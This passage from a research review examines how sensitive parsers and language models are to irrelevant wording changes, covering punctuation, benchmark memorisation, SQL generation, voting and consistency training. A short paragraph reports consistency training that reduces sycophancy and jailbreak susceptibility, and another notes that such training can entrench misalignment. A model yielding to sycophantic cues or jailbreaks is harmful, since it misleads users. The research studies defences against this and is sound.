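The experiment by Søgaard and colleagues is more conclusive because it included a version of UUParser trained without commas and full stops. The standard parser lost 4.9 points when punctuation was removed. On normal text, the version trained without punctuation scored about 2.0 points lower than the standard one, so about that much of the loss reflects information that punctuation provided. The other 2.9 points reflect over-reliance on punctuation, since the standard parser could have avoided this loss if it had learned to make full use of the words.

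UUParser doesn't use part-of-speech tags, so tagging errors can't explain its sensitivity. With heavy dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off 80% of the network's activations during training, the score dropped even more when punctuation was missing, from 90.4% to 84.7%.

### Errors from earlier steps

Stanza splits text into sentences and tags the words before it builds a tree, so a mistake in an early step can spread to the later ones. This happened in the 44 cases where a new number made Stanza split a sentence.

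The evidence on tagging is less direct. Foster found that a parser's analysis changed most often when a mistake replaced a word with one from another part of speech, but such a mistake also changes the grammar the parser has to analyse. Kalpakchi and Boye counted a changed tag as a changed tree but did not report how many of the differences began with a changed tag. One could find out by giving the parser the same tags for every version of a sentence and checking whether the links still change.

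### Memorised questions

A language model that has seen a public benchmark during training may do better on the original wording than on a paraphrase. In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in four SQL benchmarks. They had GPT-5 use the gold query and the schema to write ten paraphrases of each question. They then ranked the paraphrases by how far their dependency trees differed from the original's, removed those with low embedding similarity, and tested six models on the rest.

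The table shows the average Kendall's *τ* between a paraphrase's rank and the change in accuracy. A value of −1 means accuracy fell with every step away from the original grammar, and 0 means no trend.

| Benchmark | Released | Average *τ* | Accuracy compared with the original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 | Falls from the closest paraphrase onwards |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 | Holds for about three ranks, then falls |
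| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 | Begins to fall around the sixth rank |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 | Stays almost level |

Safarzadeh and colleagues argue that a general weakness with unfamiliar grammar would affect BIRD too, especially because its queries are the most complex. They also found that longer questions and fewer shared words did not explain the decline. In the failures they inspected, the paraphrases still contained the words needed to find the right tables and columns.

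They repeated the Spider test with paraphrases by another model, LLaMA-4 Maverick, and describe the decline in accuracy as comparable to that in the main test. But at the tenth rank, accuracy was only 6.2 to 8.0 points lower than on the original questions, whereas in the main test it was more than 10 points lower for every model. The choice of paraphraser may therefore explain part of the effect.

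The paraphrases may also have made some BIRD questions easier. One original question refers to schools under "the Elementary School District", while its paraphrase uses "DOC 52", the exact column and code needed in the query. BIRD supplies this code in a separate hint, but repeating it in the question could help and offset any loss from the new wording.

Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the link with release dates is only a correlation, because older benchmarks may also differ in difficulty or style. They did not examine the models' training data. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) made a more direct comparison using questions about cause and effect, and found models no more consistent across paraphrases of sentences from their training data than of unseen ones. Memorisation may matter for SQL benchmarks without being a general cause of inconsistency.

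### Training on more numbers

If a parser has seen too few different years, the obvious remedy is to train it on more. Kalpakchi and Boye made 20 copies of every training and development sentence that contained a four-digit number, each with a new number, and retrained all of Stanza's components. None of the 20 numbers were among the 50 used for testing.

The table compares the original parsers with the retrained ones. The last two columns count the batches in which at least two trees differed, whether or not the parser got the original sentence right.

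| Language | Edited sentences right, training | Edited sentences right, development | Batches with differing trees, training | Batches with differing trees, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.1% → 99.6% | 7.1% → 0% | 73 of 223 → 1 of 230 | 9 of 14 → 10 of 14 |
| Swedish | 66.7% → 92.7% | 18.2% → 40.0% | 38 of 106 → 1 of 105 | 4 of 5 → 2 of 5 |
| Russian | 25.5% → 69.9% | 19.2% → 18.4% | 194 of 1,395 → 82 of 1,402 | 44 of 265 → 72 of 265 |
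| Ukrainian | 24.1% → 99.0% | 7.1% → 9.2% | 26 of 102 → 0 of 103 | 15 of 28 → 14 of 29 |

The parsers became far more accurate and consistent on sentences from the training data, but improved little or not at all on the development data, apart from the five Swedish sentences. Kalpakchi and Boye suspect overfitting. Each of these training sentences now appeared 21 times in almost the same form, so a parser could memorize its tree.

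They describe the consistency of errors as on par with or better than before, but it fell on the Russian development data. Of the batches whose original the parser got wrong, 173 of 212 had consistent errors before and 149 of 217 did after. The Russian set is by far the largest of the four development sets, and the drop is too big to attribute to the choice of sentences.

The largest number of clusters in any batch fell from ten to four. However, only one batch, in English, had ten clusters, and the average number of clusters stayed at 2.13 in the inconsistent Russian development batches whose original was parsed wrongly.

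The experiment also had no control parser retrained in the same way on the unaltered treebank. Cai and colleagues showed that retraining with a new random seed alone can change trees, so both the gains and the losses may partly come from retraining. Because all the components were retrained together, it is also unclear from the results which of them improved. Sentence splitting did become more stable, as new numbers caused a split in 13 cases instead of 44.

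### Hiding the detail from the parser

Another remedy is to remove the detail before parsing, as Kalpakchi and Boye did when they replaced four-digit numbers with NNNN. A user who did this and put the numbers back after parsing would get the same tree for any year. But the year test would then show nothing about the parser, and other edits, such as writing "the eighties" instead of a year, could still change the tree.

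Accuracy did not reliably improve. On the training data, it rose by 12.9 points in English but fell by 1.6 to 3.7 points in the other three languages. On the development data, the parser got six more Russian sentences and one more Swedish sentence right, with no change in English or Ukrainian.

The replacement also discards the original digits, which can help distinguish years from weights and distances, a task Kalpakchi and Boye mention as a possible use of parsed numbers. They speculate that 0000 might work better than NNNN because Stanza's sentence splitter works with characters and may handle a token without letters more easily, but they did not test this.

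Training without punctuation hides a cue in the same way, but lowers the score on normal text by two points. By Søgaard and colleagues' scores, the change raises the average score if more than about 41% of the text lacks commas and full stops (2.0/4.9), or if more than about 16% has as many stray marks as their most severe test (2.0/12.4).

### Writing SQL through a fixed program

A system that uses a language model to write SQL can limit the choices the model has to make. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5-mini fill in a JSON record with fields for the selected columns, tables, joins, conditions, grouping and sorting, and a fixed program then compiled the record into SQL. The same record always gives the same query, so any remaining variation comes from how the model fills in the fields.

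Ten queries were generated for each of the 1,034 Spider questions, both directly and with the compiler. Agreement here is the share of a question's correct queries that have the most common structure.

| Measure | Direct SQL | Through the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with the right result | 74.2% | 78.5% |
| Agreement among correct queries | 0.552 | 0.632 |
| Different structures per question | 1.908 | 2.527 |

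Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, but the queries as a whole became more varied. The higher agreement among correct queries is also hard to interpret. A question scores zero if it has no correct query that the analysis program can read, so the average can rise just because more questions have one, even if the correct queries are no more alike.

The compiler introduces its own errors. About 3% of attempts did not compile. When asked how many car models are produced in the USA, the model sometimes left the table of countries out of the record, so the query failed. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the paraphrase test with this method, so its effect on consistency when questions are reworded is unknown.

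The idea is older than current language models. *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback* (2017) describes an earlier system, GUSP, that also converted an intermediate form into SQL by fixed rules. GUSP answered 74.8% of questions about flights correctly, and 83.5% after its developer added handwritten rules for ambiguous cases. The paper's own parser wrote SQL directly and reached 79.2% without such rules, which take a lot of work to extend to more complex queries.

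A simpler measure is to clean up the solved examples that many systems show the model along with the question. If two examples handle the same request differently, the output may depend on which one the system retrieves. *Know Your Context Bank* (2026) reports that removing contradictory examples improved consistency by 10.0 points for one convention and 16.7 for another. Fine-tuning on a cleaned set also worked better than fine-tuning on a random set of the same size. But the cleaning had also removed wrong examples, so this result doesn't show that making examples consistent is enough to improve training.

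### Voting

Instead of changing the model, one can ask it several times and keep the most common answer. *ReToolSQL* (2026) uses a method suited to SQL:

1. Generate 16 queries for the same question at a high temperature.
2. Run them all and discard any that fail or return nothing.
3. Group the rest by their results.
4. Return a query from the largest group.

The method relies on correct queries returning the same result while wrong ones return varied results. It needs 16 times as many model outputs as a single attempt, and it can never return an empty table, even when that is the right answer.

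Voting can also combine answers to paraphrases of a question instead of repeated attempts at the same wording. Faghih and colleagues calculated the effect this would have for 13 models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average accuracy was 87.4% with the original wording and 82.2% over all wordings. A majority vote raised it to 86.1%, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

Voting seldom beat the original wording, though. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, it was more than one point better in 5 of 52 cases and more than one point worse in 27. This comparison may understate the benefit to users, whose questions may resemble an average paraphrase more than a carefully edited benchmark question.

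Safarzadeh and colleagues' 2025 test of GPT-4o-mini puts an upper limit on what voting could gain for SQL. At least one of ten paraphrases led to a correct query for 84.6% of the questions, compared with 81.3% for ten attempts at the same wording. No method that selects one of the ten queries can exceed these figures, and a majority vote would usually do worse. The paraphrases also came from the gold queries, which a real system doesn't have.

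Faghih and colleagues also had models write paraphrases of a question and then answer it given all the paraphrases. On a set of factual questions, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but all six also gave more wrong ones because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

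### Training for agreement

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to train a model to be less sensitive to wording. One is to add more wordings to the training data, as Kalpakchi and Boye did with numbers. The other is to penalise the model directly when its outputs for different wordings differ.

When such training doesn't use labelled answers, it is called consistency training. In the notation used earlier, with *g*₁ and *g*₂ as two irrelevant edits and *d* as a measure of difference, the objective given in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is to minimise the average of

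*d*(*f*(*g*₁(*x*)), *f*(*g*₂(*x*)))

A model that always gives the same output reaches the minimum loss of zero, so the training needs something else to keep the answers useful. Because the training has no labels to correct the model against, it can also entrench bad behaviour, as the paper's title warns.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, train a model on its own majority vote. The model answers each question under 4 to 15 differently worded prompts. If more than half of the answers agree, that answer becomes the training target for all the prompts. Another loss term pulls the model's less confident predictions towards the most confident ones in the majority.

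For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, output agreement rose by an average of 11.6 points across 11 classification tasks. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by an average of 8.9 points. Most of these gains came from the majority vote, since training on it alone raised F1 by 8.4 points and agreement by 11.7. The gains varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Output agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
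| HellaSwag: choose the likeliest continuation | 50.9% → 77.0% | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| ANLI R1: does one text follow from another? | 52.3% → 78.9% | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| CB: the same kind of question | 46.7% → 50.3% | 31.7 → 31.8 |
| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 74.3% → 75.2% | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5 → 10.0 |

On the last three tasks, the majority answer was often wrong, so the training made the model slightly more consistent without making it more accurate. A parser trained this way could likewise learn to repeat its most common wrong tree. Hejabi and colleagues tested only classification, where the model chooses from a short list of labels, so it is unclear how well the method would work for trees or queries.

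Other recent results on accuracy are also encouraging. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model when its answers to paraphrases of a question agreed, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) fine-tuned a model on paraphrases chosen to be difficult. This mainly made the model fail on fewer wordings of the same question, with little sign that it had learned new facts.

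In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question, as it would without the cue. This made the model less susceptible to such cues. Because the model was trained on its own responses, the method avoids the loss of ability that outdated training examples can cause.

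### When a system ignores too much

A system that learns to ignore edits may also ignore the ones that matter. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) altered the instructions for programming tasks, gave them to six language models, and ran the resulting code against the original tests. With 90% of the instructions deleted, the code still passed in 85% of cases. The remaining text could hardly specify the task, so the models had probably recognised it and reproduced a familiar solution. The models also often treated edits that changed the meaning as unimportant. Gui and colleagues found the same weakness when models restored the original numbers in altered proofs.

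These studies show that insensitivity is a problem, but they don't show that training for consistency causes it. *Never the Number* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a model fine-tuned to write SQL. Its developers standardised the trigger words in the training data, so that the model accepted a narrower range of expressions. The outputs became more consistent, but the model handled paraphrases less well. Adding random noise to the inputs, by contrast, made the model better at handling malformed questions.

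Stability that depends on trigger words can be fragile. When Vasu and Mangannavar misspelt words in the questions, their regex baseline, which relies on trigger words, returned the right result for only 48.7% of the questions, compared with 79.6% for the fine-tuned model.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, accounts for this problem by measuring robustness as the drop in success from paraphrasing divided by the difference in success between correct and wrong instructions. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time with the correct instruction, 87% with a paraphrase and 80% with a wrong instruction. The paraphrase lowers success by only 3 points, but the correct instruction raises it by only 10 points over the wrong one, so 30% of the instruction's effect is lost. For an SQL parser, the wrong instruction could be a question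 with *before* in place of *after*.

*Position* (2026) argues that training should remove the influence of a user's background only where it is irrelevant to the task. One way to pursue this is to train on both edits that should change the answer and edits that shouldn't. Hejabi and colleagues describe a method by Yan and colleagues (2024) that makes a model's internal representations of paraphrased instructions more similar, while making those of examples with the same instruction but different inputs and answers less similar. The method raised accuracy by an average of 2.5% over ordinary instruction training.

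Hejabi and colleagues checked their model for a loss of sensitivity by measuring distances between its internal representations. On RTE, which also tests whether one text follows from another, examples with the same label moved closer together (from 0.022 to 0.018), while the two labels moved further apart (from 0.028 to 0.032). At least on this task, therefore, the model had not become consistent by treating all inputs alike.
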